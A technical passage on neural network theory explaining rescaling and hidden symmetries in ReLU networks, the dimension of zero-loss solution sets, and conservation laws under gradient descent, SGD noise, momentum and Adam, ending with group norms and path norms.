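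Stock and Gribonval (2023) and Bona-Pellissier and co-authors (2022) studied whether small changes to the weights, other than rescaling, can leave the outputs on a finite set of inputs unchanged. Permutations rarely matter here, since the reordered network is usually far away. According to Lanzillotta and Hofmann's *Flat oceans* (2026), Stock and Gribonval describe a network by the products of weights along its paths, which rescaling doesn't affect. The outputs depend linearly on these products as long as no unit switches on or off at any of the chosen inputs. Local identifiability is then mostly a linear algebra problem, although not every list of numbers is a possible list of path products. Bona-Pellissier and co-authors take this restriction into account and derive conditions on the rank of a matrix. For one hidden layer, Stock and Gribonval's condition is both necessary and sufficient.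 In 2023 Bona-Pellissier and co-authors also gave conditions for full identifiability in networks that narrow towards the output, with examples that Phuong and Lampert's theorem doesn't cover.

Networks of different depths can also compute the same function. The ramp above needs only one hidden layer, but it also equals $\sigma(1 - \sigma(1-x))$, which has two. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses an identity of this kind to prove that symmetries acting on one layer at a time can't account for all equivalent ReLU networks, because such symmetries never change the number of layers.

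### Hidden symmetries

Grigsby and colleagues call any redundancy beyond rescaling and permutation a hidden symmetry. The simplest comes from a unit that never activates. Units from the second hidden layer onwards receive only zeros and positive numbers, so a unit there with negative incoming weights and a negative bias always outputs 0. Small changes to its incoming weights and any changes to its outgoing weights leave the network's function unchanged.

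Two units in consecutive layers may also never be active together, and then the weight between them does not affect the function. For example, in the network $\sigma(\sigma(-x) - w\,\sigma(x-1))$ with $w > 0$, the inner unit $\sigma(x-1)$ is active only for $x > 1$, where the outer unit is off. The network therefore computes $\sigma(-x)$ for every positive $w$.

A unit that is always on acts as a linear unit, which allows a different kind of change to the weights. Suppose two second-layer units receive inputs $a, b \ge 0$ and compute $\sigma(a + (1+t)b)$ and $\sigma(a + (2-t)b)$, and the output adds the two. The sum is $2a + 3b$ for every $t$ between −1 and 2. Gegenfurtner and colleagues fully describe which generic weight settings are equivalent, including those with such linear units, for a class of networks with two hidden layers that they call bottleneck architectures. Their description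 leads to a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two settings compute the same function.

Later layers can also mask the effects of earlier layers. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that if some second-layer unit is active anywhere on the boundary of a first-layer unit, every equivalent generic setting must have that same boundary. If all the second-layer units are off along the whole boundary, the boundary leaves no crease in the function, and it may be possible to move it without changing the function. Checking a network two layers at a time can miss redundancies. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network isn't.

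Duplicate units are another exception. If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters:

$$v_1\sigma(ux) + v_2\sigma(ux) = (v_1 + v_2)\,\sigma(ux).$$

If two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias, the function depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, $v_1 + v_2$, so $v_1$ can grow without limit while $v_2$ falls by the same amount. This holds for any activation function, and the equivalent settings form a straight line rather than a curve. Random weights almost never contain exact duplicate units, but the solution set of a wide network includes settings that do.

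If a layer has one spare unit, duplicating units can connect the layer's different orderings. Suppose units A and B are in use and unit C has outgoing weights of zero, so C's incoming weights don't affect the network's output.

1. Change C's incoming weights until they match A's, then transfer A's outgoing weights to C. Now A is spare.
2. Change A's incoming weights to match B's, and transfer B's outgoing weights to A. Now B is spare.
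3. Change B's incoming weights to match C's, and transfer C's outgoing weights to B.

The three steps swap A and B without changing the function at any point. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) analyses the shape that the exact fits form in networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that at some minimal width only one setting of the weights, apart from its permutations, fits the data exactly. Under this assumption, the exact fits of a wider network form flat pieces that connect to one another. A ReLU network can't strictly meet the assumption, because rescaling always gives more exact fits, but the three steps work for it too.

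### How often hidden symmetries occur

Ruling out hidden symmetries in a given network directly is impractical, so Grigsby and colleagues estimated its functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. They took the derivative of the network's outputs on many inputs with respect to every weight, and found the rank of the resulting matrix. The functional dimension is the highest rank that any finite set of inputs can give. It can't exceed $S - H$, the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units.

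Two weight settings that compute the same function can have different functional dimensions. In the one-unit network $v \cdot \max(0, ux)$, the settings $(u, v) = (5, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$ both output zero everywhere. At $(5, 0)$, a small change to $v$ changes the function, so the functional dimension is 1. At $(0, 0)$, changing either weight alone does nothing, and the functional dimension is 0. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* gives more examples of this, and others where the settings that compute a given function form several disconnected pieces.

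Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random initialisations for each of several small architectures, all with one output and the same number of inputs as units in each hidden layer. The table shows how many initialisations reached the maximum functional dimension.

| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The rest probably had continuous hidden symmetries. (The estimated rank can be too low if the sampled inputs miss something, but Grigsby and colleagues used 100 times as many inputs as the maximum dimension, and their conclusions didn't depend on that number.) Hidden symmetries therefore became more common with depth and less common with width, but the width result depended on widening the input too. With the input dimension fixed at 5, networks with wider hidden layers were slightly less likely to reach the maximum dimension.

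Some units can never activate because their incoming weights and bias are all negative, but they explain only a little of this shortfall. At width 5, a unit beyond the first hidden layer has five incoming weights and a bias, which are all negative with probability 1/64. About 15% of the networks with three hidden layers should therefore contain such a unit, but 75% fell short of the maximum. At width 15, the probability per unit is only 1 in 65,536.

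When many networks reached the maximum, the others clustered at values spaced roughly one network width apart. These networks have a single output, so an inactive unit in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing weight and removes the width plus one, which is close to the observed spacing. Grigsby and colleagues doubted that inactive units were responsible because they expected each one to remove twice the width, counting its incoming and outgoing weights.

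These were tiny, untrained networks, so the percentages say little about how redundant a large trained network is.

### Solutions that agree only on the training data

Some changes to the weights alter the network's scores but not the loss. The cross-entropy loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged. Zhao and colleagues list this as a symmetry of softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. In the 784–100–10 network, one can add the same vector of 101 numbers to each output's incoming weights and bias. This gives 101 independent directions in which the weights can move, one more than rescaling gives. Like rescaling, these changes leave the predicted probabilities the same on every input.

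Much more freedom comes from having a finite training set. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, calculated the dimension of the set of weights with zero training loss. Suppose a network has $S$ parameters and $k$ outputs and trains on $n$ examples with squared error. The loss is zero exactly when all $kn$ outputs equal their targets, so the weights must satisfy $kn$ equations in $S$ unknowns. One equation in three-dimensional space typically cuts out a surface, and two typically cut out a curve. In the same way, each equation here typically removes one dimension, which leaves

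$$S - kn.$$

This can fail if the equations depend on one another at a solution. Cooper therefore uses Sard's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, such dependence occurs only for a negligible set of targets, so an arbitrarily small change to the targets can avoid it.

The theorem requires a smooth activation function, distinct inputs and more parameters than equations. These conditions don't guarantee that a solution exists. For networks with one output, Cooper proves that one does if the last hidden layer has more units than there are training examples and the activation is a smoothed version of ReLU that is exactly zero for negative inputs. At a typical solution, the Hessian has $kn$ positive eigenvalues and $S - kn$ that are zero.

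The one-example problem with solutions $uv = 1$ fits this count, since two parameters minus one equation leaves a curve. Rescaling accounts for that whole solution set, but for almost none of the solution set in a large network. The 784–100–10 ReLU network has 79,510 parameters and 10 outputs, so with 1,000 examples the predicted dimension is $79{,}510 - 10{,}000 = 69{,}510$. Only 100 of those dimensions, or 0.14%, come from rescaling.

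Cooper's theorem doesn't strictly apply to this network, because ReLU isn't smooth and 100 hidden units are too few to guarantee that an exact fit exists. Still, wherever the outputs are differentiable, 10,000 outputs can respond to small weight changes in at most 10,000 independent ways, so at least 69,510 independent directions leave them all unchanged to first order. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) makes the same argument, with one constraint per example.

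These dimensions don't determine whether the set of solutions is connected, and Cooper (2020) notes in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* that it may not be. Proofs that it is connected need stronger assumptions, often much wider layers than people use. Still, experimenters have often found paths between separately trained networks along which the loss barely rises.

All points on one orbit have the same test error because they compute the same function. Points of the larger set only have to agree on the training inputs. Add a bias to the one-unit network, so that $f(x) = v \cdot \max(0, ux + b)$, and train it on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$. The solutions satisfy $v(u + b) = 1$ with $u + b > 0$, which is a two-dimensional surface. Rescaling covers one of the two dimensions. To move along the other, fix $v = 1$ and set $u = 1 - b$:

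| $b$ | $u$ | Output at $x = 1$ | Output at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

All three networks have zero training loss, but if the correct answer at $x = 2$ is 2, only the first generalises. Their losses are equal, so which one training reaches depends on where it starts and how it proceeds. In the 784–100–10 network, wherever the functional dimension is at its maximum, only 100 directions preserve the function on all inputs. At least 69,410 of the directions that preserve the training outputs must therefore change the output on some other input.

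### The flat directions of trained networks

Cooper's count predicts no exact solutions when there are more equations than parameters. Trained networks can still have many flat directions in that case. Lanzillotta and Hofmann showed this in November 2026 with ReLU networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, each compressed to 256 numbers. The networks had three hidden layers of 64 units, ten outputs and 25,418 parameters. Lanzillotta and Hofmann looked for directions in weight space that left the outputs on 10,000 training images unchanged to first order. Those images give 100,000 outputs, more than the number of parameters, so counting equations doesn't guarantee that any such direction exists.

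They measured three ReLU networks from different random seeds and one leaky ReLU network, each when its training error reached 0.1%.

| Network | Output-preserving directions | From rescaling | Rescaling's share | Explained by neither rescaling nor a flat ocean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, seed 0 | 3,221 | 192 | 6.0% | 18 |
| ReLU, seed 1 | 3,283 | 192 | 5.8% | 6 |
| ReLU, seed 2 | 3,824 | 192 | 5.0% | 47 |
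| Leaky ReLU, seed 0 | 1,211 | 192 | 15.9% | 153 |

Rescaling contributes one flat direction for each of the 192 hidden units. Most of the other flat directions belong to what Lanzillotta and Hofmann call a flat ocean, a large region without bends in which the outputs on the dataset stay constant or nearly so. Rescaling orbits curve, so a straight step along a rescaling direction soon changes the outputs. Straight steps within a flat ocean can go much further before that happens. In the ReLU networks of width 64, the median distance they covered before the outputs changed noticeably was about 300 times that for random directions.

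Flat oceans exist largely because ReLU units are inactive on many of the images. A unit's incoming weights can change without effect as long as its weighted input sum stays the same on the images that activate it. If those images span only a few dimensions at the unit's inputs, the weights can change in most directions without any effect. Some units are inactive on every image. In similar networks with 128 units per layer, 75 to 86 units in the third hidden layer were inactive on all 10,000 images after 500 epochs.

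To check the rescaling directions, Lanzillotta and Hofmann rescaled units by factors of about 2.7 and 1/2.7. The largest change in any output averaged about $10^{-14}$ in the ReLU networks, which is rounding error, and 0.92 in the GELU networks of width 128 used as a control. The targets were 0 and 1, so a change of 0.92 is enough to ruin a prediction. The GELU networks had many directions along which the outputs changed very little, but their hidden layers had no clearly separate group of exactly flat directions.

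Most of these flat directions would not produce the differences in generalisation that the one-unit example shows. Lanzillotta and Hofmann examined the flat directions that change one hidden layer at a time in the ReLU networks of width 128. When they added 10,000 new images, between 93.8% and 99.0% of these directions still left every output unchanged to first order, whether the new images came from the training set or the test set. Networks trained on all 60,000 images had more flat directions than networks trained on only 1,000, when both were measured on those same 1,000 images.

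Network size had the opposite effect to the one Grigsby and colleagues found at initialisation. After 500 epochs, the flat directions made up 6.7% of the second hidden layer's parameters at width 32 and 87.9% at width 256. At width 128, going from two hidden layers to five reduced the share from 79.9% to zero. The results don't conflict, because Grigsby and colleagues studied untrained networks and looked for changes that preserve the function on every input. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found that the flat directions accumulate during training. Almost all of those present when training error reached 0.1% remained at epoch 500, and new ones joined them. They leave open why training does this.

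## Which of the rescaled solutions does training reach?

The loss is the same at every point of an orbit, so the point training reaches depends on the starting weights, the noise in stochastic gradient descent and any weight decay. They have this effect because gradient descent is not rescaling-invariant. Two equivalent networks usually stop being equivalent after a single step.

### One step from two equivalent networks

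Multiplying a weight by $c$ divides its gradient by $c$. Suppose we rescale a unit with $c = 10$, which makes its incoming weights ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller. A change to an incoming weight must now be ten times larger to have the same effect on the function, so the gradient for that weight is ten times smaller. Gradient descent therefore takes a step ten times smaller, when it would need one ten times larger to keep the two networks equivalent. Relative to their size, the incoming weights move 100 times less than before, and by the same argument the outgoing weights move 100 times more.

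In the one-unit network $f(x) = v \cdot \max(0, ux)$, the weights $(u, v) = (0.1, 0.1)$ and $(100, 0.0001)$ both output 0.01 at $x = 1$. If the target is 1.01 and the loss is half the squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is −1. The gradient is then $-v$ for $u$ and $-u$ for $v$, so a gradient descent step of size 1 increases each weight by the value of the other.

| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after | Loss after |
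|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.01 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| (100, 0.0001) | 0.01 | (100.0001, 100.0001) | about 10,000 | about 50 million |

The loss was 0.5 for both networks before the step. In the second network, the large weight barely changed, while the small one grew a millionfold. Neyshabur and colleagues give this example in *Path-SGD* and point out that shrinking all the weights after each step wouldn't solve the problem. If a network contains two such units, each with its own input and output, and we rescale only one, then after the step the rescaled unit outputs about 10,000 and the other 0.04. Multiplying all the weights by a common factor can't make the two outputs equal again.

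### Balanced and unbalanced starts on MNIST

In the 2017 chapter, Neyshabur and colleagues compared equivalent starting points on MNIST, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units each. In the balanced network, the random weights into a unit with $n$ inputs had a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives every unit an incoming norm close to 1. To unbalance the network, they picked a hidden unit at random 2,000 times, with replacement. Each time, they multiplied the unit's incoming weights by $10c$ and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor, where $c$ came from a log-normal distribution. This should change about 1,770 of the 8,000 hidden units, some of them more than once.

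Both networks began with the same loss, but Neyshabur and colleagues found that SGD lowered it far more from the balanced start. In *Path-SGD* they repeated the comparison on three more image datasets, and also with AdaGrad, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The unbalanced start considerably hurt both SGD and AdaGrad, and in many cases the errors were too high to fit on the plots.

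They say they chose the step size, a power of ten, separately for each dataset. If they used the same step size for both starts, part of the gap may have arisen because it suited only the balanced network. Smaller steps would probably have prevented blow-ups like the one in the table, but training would have been slower.

### The difference that gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The weights then move continuously, with velocity $-\nabla L(w)$. For a hidden unit, let $n_{\text{in}}$ be the norm of its incoming weights, bias included, and $n_{\text{out}}$ the norm of its outgoing weights, and define

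$$\Delta = n_{\text{in}}^2 - n_{\text{out}}^2.$$

Differentiating with respect to time and substituting the velocity gives

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = -2\Big(\sum_{\text{in}} w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} - \sum_{\text{out}} w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\Big) = 0.$$

The bracket is zero because the gradient is perpendicular to the orbit, so $\Delta$ keeps its initial value throughout training for each hidden unit. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for fully connected networks with ReLU, leaky ReLU or linear activations, including at the kinks, where the ordinary derivative doesn't exist. Summing over a layer's units shows that the difference between the squared norms of adjacent layers is constant too, which they also prove for convolutional networks. Here "balanced" means that a unit's incoming and outgoing norms are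 equal, whereas the 2017 chapter compares the incoming norms of different units.

In the one-unit network, gradient flow keeps $u^2 - v^2$ constant. In the one-example problem, the solutions form the curve $uv = 1$. The flow from (0.1, 0.1), where the difference is 0, ends at (1, 1). The flow from the equivalent start (100, 0.0001), where the difference is about 10,000, ends at about (100, 0.01). Both trained networks compute the same function, but the sum of squared weights is 2 in the first and about 10,000 in the second.

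Gradient flow conserves each unit's difference, so the starting weights determine which point on the final orbit training reaches. Rescaling a unit by $c$ changes its difference to $c^2 n_{\text{in}}^2 - n_{\text{out}}^2/c^2$. This strictly increases with $c$ unless all the unit's weights are zero, so in a network with one hidden layer only one value of $c$ gives the required difference. The point is also unique in deeper networks whose orbits have full dimension. In these networks, the sum of squared weights is a strictly convex function of the logarithms of the rescaling factors, and each unit's $\Delta$ is half the function's slope with respect to the logarithm of that unit's factor, so no two points on the orbit can share all their differences.

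Du and colleagues checked the law with ordinary gradient descent on a three-layer ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs. They drew all the weights from the same distribution, so the layers with more weights started with larger norms.

| Weight layer | Squared norm at the start (expected) | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 55.50 |
| Second | 1 | 45.65 |
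| Third | 0.1 | 45.46 |

The squared norms of the first two layers differed by about 9 at the start of training and 9.85 at the end, while both grew by about 45. Their ratio therefore fell from 10 to 1.2. Small starting weights lead to nearly balanced layers because gradient descent barely changes this difference, which becomes small compared with the weights as they grow.

The law also helps in proofs. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) notes that analyses of two-layer ReLU networks often use it to relate the size of each outgoing weight to the norm of the incoming weights, which leaves one fewer unknown.

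Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have no further quantities that are conserved for every dataset, apart from functions of the known ones. They found all the directions in which training can move the weights, across all possible datasets, including directions that arise only by alternating between datasets. The number of independent conserved quantities is the number of parameters minus the number of independent directions, which is exactly $r$ for $r$ hidden units. Their algorithm also found no further conserved quantities for some deeper ReLU networks. Training on a particular dataset can conserve more quantities. For instance, if a pixel is black in every training image, the weights leading out of it never change.

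Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove in *Transformative or Conservative?* that adding a skip connection to a block doesn't change its conservation laws.

For two linear layers with no activation between them, gradient flow conserves the matrix $W_1W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$. This matrix is symmetric, so with 64 units between the layers it contains 2,080 independent numbers, but the layers' matrix symmetry has 4,096 dimensions. Some continuous symmetries, here the rotations, therefore have no conserved quantity of their own.

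### Finite steps and weight decay

With a finite step size $\eta$, gradient descent changes $\Delta$ slightly. Write $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ for the gradients of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Expanding the squares after one step gives

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \Delta + \eta^2\big(\|g_{\text{in}}\|^2 - \|g_{\text{out}}\|^2\big).$$

The term proportional to $\eta$ disappears, again because the gradient is perpendicular to the orbit. If we halve the step size and take twice as many steps, each step contributes about a quarter as much, so the total change halves. Marcotte and colleagues (2025) also prove, under some assumptions, that SGD preserves the laws up to an error that scales with the square of the step size.

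Du and colleagues control this error when factorising a matrix into two smaller ones by using step sizes that shrink like $t^{-(1/2+\delta)}$ with $\delta > 0$, so that the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. They prove that if the factors start small, they stay nearly balanced with high probability.

In the one-unit network, the second-order term always moves the weights towards balance, provided the steps aren't too large. Let $q$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $uv$. The gradients are then $qv$ for $u$ and $qu$ for $v$, and the formula becomes

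$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta^2 q^2)\,\Delta.$$

In the one-step example, $\eta = 1$ and $q = -1$, so $\Delta$ fell from 10,000 to 0. The two weights became equal, but the output became 10,000. With a step size of 0.01, the same formula gives a reduction in $\Delta$ of only 0.01%. Once the network fits its data, $q$ is zero and $\Delta$ stops changing.

Larger steps can delay that stop. Gradient descent on neural networks often enters the *edge of stability*, where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is about $2/\eta$ and the weights oscillate instead of settling. On the curve $uv = 1$, the largest eigenvalue is $u^2 + v^2$. If it is too large, each step overshoots the curve, so $q$ keeps changing sign, $q^2$ stays positive, and $\Delta$ keeps shrinking. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, study a smooth curve through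 the middle of these oscillations and show that the imbalance shrinks as long as the oscillation lasts, then freezes, generally at a nonzero value. An end point is stable only if $u^2 + v^2 \le 2/\eta$. With a step size of 0.1, $|u^2 - v^2|$ can be at most 19.9, so gradient descent can't settle at (100, 0.01), where gradient flow ended. Settling there would require a step size of at most about 0.0002.

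Weight decay removes the imbalance much more directly. It adds $-\gamma w$ to the velocity, where $\gamma$ is its strength, and the same calculation as before gives

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = -2\gamma\Delta, \qquad \Delta(t) = e^{-2\gamma t}\Delta(0).$$

With constant weight decay, $\Delta$ therefore shrinks exponentially. Marcotte and colleagues (2025) prove that every conservation law that holds without weight decay can be converted in this way into one that holds with it, even if the decay strength changes during training.

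Kunin and colleagues combined the effects of finite steps and weight decay in one formula. They tested it on the convolutional network VGG-16, trained on the small photographs of Tiny ImageNet. The predicted differences between channel norms in adjacent layers matched the measured ones almost perfectly. With strong weight decay, the differences fell exponentially to zero. With weaker decay, the gradient terms made them follow complicated curves.

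Ordinary weight decay doesn't necessarily erase the starting imbalance. Kunin and colleagues trained with a step size of 0.1 and batches of 256 images for 100 epochs, which is about 39,000 steps, or $t \approx 3{,}900$. About 46% of the initial difference would remain with $\gamma = 0.0001$, but only 0.04% with $\gamma = 0.001$.

### How gradient noise selects a point

SGD computes each gradient from a few examples, so the gradient contains random noise. Rescaling preserves the loss on every example, so the gradient of every batch is perpendicular to the orbit, and the noise doesn't change $\Delta$ to first order. Only the second-order term can change $\Delta$, and in the one-unit network it always reduces the imbalance.

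At a minimum, $q$ averages to zero over the examples, but $q^2$ doesn't. If $C_0$ is the variance of $q$ across examples and each batch has $S$ examples, each step reduces $\Delta$ on average by a fraction $\eta^2 C_0/S$. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) derive the same exponential decay from a continuous model of SGD and call it the law of balance.

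One of their examples has the loss $(uvx - y)^2$, where $y$ equals $x$ plus random noise. If $x$ and the noise both have variance 1, then $C_0$ is about 4 near the best fit. With a step size of 0.01, the imbalance $u^2 - v^2$ halves about every 1,700 steps with one example per batch, and about every 170,000 steps with 100 examples per batch. In their simulations, the imbalance stayed constant under gradient descent without noise and decayed to zero under SGD. It diverged when they added independent random noise to the weights, because that noise isn't perpendicular to the orbit.

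A unit with many incoming and outgoing weights doesn't generally end up with equal norms. Let $V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$ be the total variance, across examples, of the gradients of its incoming and outgoing weights. At a minimum, the average change in $\Delta$ per step is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{S}\,(V_{\text{in}} - V_{\text{out}}).$$

The drift therefore stops when the noise is equal on both sides of the unit. Multiplying the incoming weights by $c$ divides $V_{\text{in}}$ by $c^2$ and multiplies $V_{\text{out}}$ by $c^2$, so the two are equal only when $c^4 = V_{\text{in}}/V_{\text{out}}$. If the incoming weights are larger than at this point, their gradients are less noisy, so $\Delta$ falls and the unit moves back towards it.

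*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves for a broad class of symmetries, including rescaling, that such a point exists and is normally unique. Its position on the orbit doesn't depend on where training started. In the 2023 paper, SGD behaved as predicted on a two-layer ReLU network with 20 inputs and 20 outputs. It balanced the noise almost exactly and the norms of the two layers only approximately.

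The time this takes depends on the noise level $\eta/S$. With strong noise, the weights are close to the equilibrium early in training. With weak noise, most of the drift along the orbit happens after the loss has levelled off, and a run may end long before the drift is complete.

The drift also stops if the network fits every example perfectly, since every gradient is then zero and the noise disappears. Ziyin and colleagues consider this case irrelevant for large language models, which have far more training text than they could fit exactly. But it matters for the networks in the 2017 chapter, which Neyshabur and colleagues trained until the truncated loss was zero. Noise could move those networks along their orbits only until they reached a perfect fit, so their final position could still depend on the starting weights.

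With weight decay included, one step of SGD changes the difference to

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\gamma)^2\,\Delta + \eta^2\big(\|g_{\text{in}}\|^2 - \|g_{\text{out}}\|^2\big),$$

where the gradients now come from a batch. The starting weights set the first value of $\Delta$, weight decay shrinks it, and noise keeps the last term from vanishing at a minimum. The value of the loss doesn't appear. In the long run the two effects reach a compromise at about $\Delta = \eta(V_{\text{in}} - V_{\text{out}})/(2\gamma S)$, which is close to balance when weight decay is strong compared with the noise.

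Ziyin, Li and Ueda describe the implicit bias of SGD under rescaling symmetry as equivalent to weight decay. This is a fair description of what happens to $u^2 - v^2$, but weight decay also shrinks the product $uv$ and so changes the function, whereas the balancing effect of the noise does not.

### Momentum and Adam

Most practical training uses more than plain SGD. A common addition is momentum, which makes each step depend partly on previous steps. In continuous time the weights then behave like a heavy ball with friction $\tau$, which obeys $\ddot w + \tau\dot w = -\nabla L(w)$. For a single unit this implies

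$$\ddot\Delta + \tau\dot\Delta = 2\big(\|\dot w_{\text{in}}\|^2 - \|\dot w_{\text{out}}\|^2\big).$$

The gradient cancels as before, but $\Delta$ now changes whenever the incoming and outgoing weights move at different speeds. In *Keep the Momentum*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024) proved that a two-layer ReLU network has no conserved quantities, even ones that depend on time and velocity as well as on the weights. Their computations for deeper ReLU networks agreed. With strong friction, though, the speeds matter less and the old law is approximately true. Kunin and colleagues found that for most standard settings, momentum gives nearly the same curves as SGD without momentum, apart from a change of time scale.

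Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Marcotte and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified version without running averages, in which every weight moves at the same speed and the sign of its gradient sets the direction. With a single weight in each of two layers, this version conserves $|u| - |v|$ instead of $u^2 - v^2$. From (2, 0.1), gradient flow reaches the curve $uv = 1$ at about (2.06, 0.49), and the simplified Adam reaches it at about (2.33, 0.43), so the choice of optimiser also affects where on the orbit training ends. For wider linear networks and for attention layers, they found no conservation laws under simplified Adam.

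Adam isn't rescaling-invariant either. It divides by the size of the gradient, which cancels the gradient's factor of $1/c$, so a weight takes the same step before and after rescaling. Invariance would require the step to grow by a factor of $c$. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* gives an example with output $ab$ and loss $(ab)^2/2$. Starting from $(1, 1)$ and from $(c, 1/c)$, the outputs after one Adam step differ by $\eta(c + 1/c - 2)$. For $c = 100$ and step size $\eta = 0.01$, the first network outputs 0.98 and the second outputs 0.

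The paper proves a more general result for optimisers that update each weight matrix using only that matrix's own gradients. To be invariant, such an optimiser would have to turn gradients that are $c$ times smaller into steps that are $c$ times larger. Gradient descent, AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay) and Lion, which uses only signs, all fail this requirement. (Optimisers built to be invariant also use information about the other weights.)

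The same paper reports an experiment on a partly trained transformer language model with 123.8 million parameters. Rescaling pairs of its matrices barely changed the validation loss, but after further training, the rescaled model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 3.78 points higher than that of the unedited model.

But an optimiser can find a good solution without keeping the network balanced. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports an experiment on recovering a low-rank matrix from two factors with very small starting weights. Muon and Shampoo, two optimisers that transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once, ended with far larger imbalances than gradient descent. Muon still recovered the matrix almost exactly, and Shampoo did better than every method tested that adjusts each weight separately.

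## How can a network's size be measured so that rescaling does not change it?

Training from two equivalent starting points can produce networks that compute the same function but have very different sums of squared weights. A measure meant to predict how well a function will perform on new data should give such networks the same value.

One way to make a measure unaffected by rescaling is to build it from quantities that rescaling can't change, such as the product of the weights along a path from an input to the output. Another is to take an ordinary norm and use its smallest value over all rescalings of the network. For one important norm, the two approaches give the same number.

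The same small network will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs, one output and no biases:

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\, x_1 + 2x_2) + \max(0,\, -2x_1 + x_2).$$

Unit 1 has incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 3. Unit 2 has incoming weights (−2, 1) and outgoing weight 1.

### Group norms

The $\ell_p$ norm of a list of numbers is $(\sum_i |z_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and for $p = \infty$ it is the largest absolute value in the list. In the 2017 chapter, Neyshabur and colleagues take the $\ell_p$ norm of the weights into each unit, outputs included, and then the $\ell_q$ norm of the resulting numbers:

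$$\mu_{p,q}(w) = \Bigg(\sum_{v} \Big(\sum_{a \to v} |w(a \to v)|^p\Big)^{q/p}\Bigg)^{1/q}.$$

This is a group norm. With $p = q = 2$, it is the square root of the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises. With $q = \infty$, it is the max-norm, the largest incoming norm of any unit.

Rescaling unit 1 by 10 gives it incoming weights (10, 20) and outgoing weight 0.3, and every one of these measures changes:

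| Measure | Original weights | Unit 1 rescaled by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights ($p = q = 1$) | 10 | 34.3 |
| Sum of squared weights ($p = q = 2$, squared) | 20 | 506.09 |
| Max-norm with $p = 1$ | 4 | 30 |
| Max-norm with $p = 2$ | 3.16 | 22.36 |

Limiting the max-norm during training had worked very well in ReLU networks, even though the measure seems crude because a single unit determines it. The chapter's explanation is that rescaling can give all the hidden units the same norm, so the largest norm is then also the typical one.

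### The path-lifting and the path norm

A path is a route from an input to an output along the network's connections. The path-lifting $\Phi(w)$ is the vector that contains, for each path, the product of the weights along it. The example has four paths, two through each hidden unit, and

$$\Phi = (3,\ 6,\ -2,\ 1).$$

When unit 1 is rescaled by 10, the first two products are still $10 \times 0.3 = 3$ and $20 \times 0.3 = 6$, because the factor of 10 cancels along every path.

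The path norm is the $\ell_p$ norm of the path-lifting,

$$\phi_p(w) = \Big(\sum_{\text{paths}} |\text{product of the weights along the path}|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

In the example, $\phi_1 = 12$ and $\phi_2 = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. If the network has biases, some paths start at a hidden or output unit instead of an input, and that unit's bias is the first factor in the product. Neyshabur and colleagues motivated the path norm in their 2015 paper by noting that large weights into a unit hardly matter if little comes out of it. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero adds nothing to the path norm, however large its incoming weights are.

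The path products also give the network's output, which is the sum, over active paths, of each path's product times the input where the path starts. A path is active if every ReLU on it is on. At $x = (1, 1)$, unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off, so the output is $3 + 6 = 9$. At $x = (-1, 2)$, both units are on, so the output is $-3 + 12 + 2 + 2 = 13$.

So $\phi_1$ limits how fast the output can change. If no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the output of a one-output network changes by at most $\varepsilon\phi_1$. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version that covers pooling and residual connections. The limit can be loose, as in the example. There, the slopes with respect to the two inputs are (3, 6) when only unit 1 is on, (−2, 1) when only unit 2 is on, and (1, 7) when both are. The absolute slopes add up to 9, 3 and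 8, so the output never changes by more than $9\varepsilon$, although $\phi_1$ is 12.

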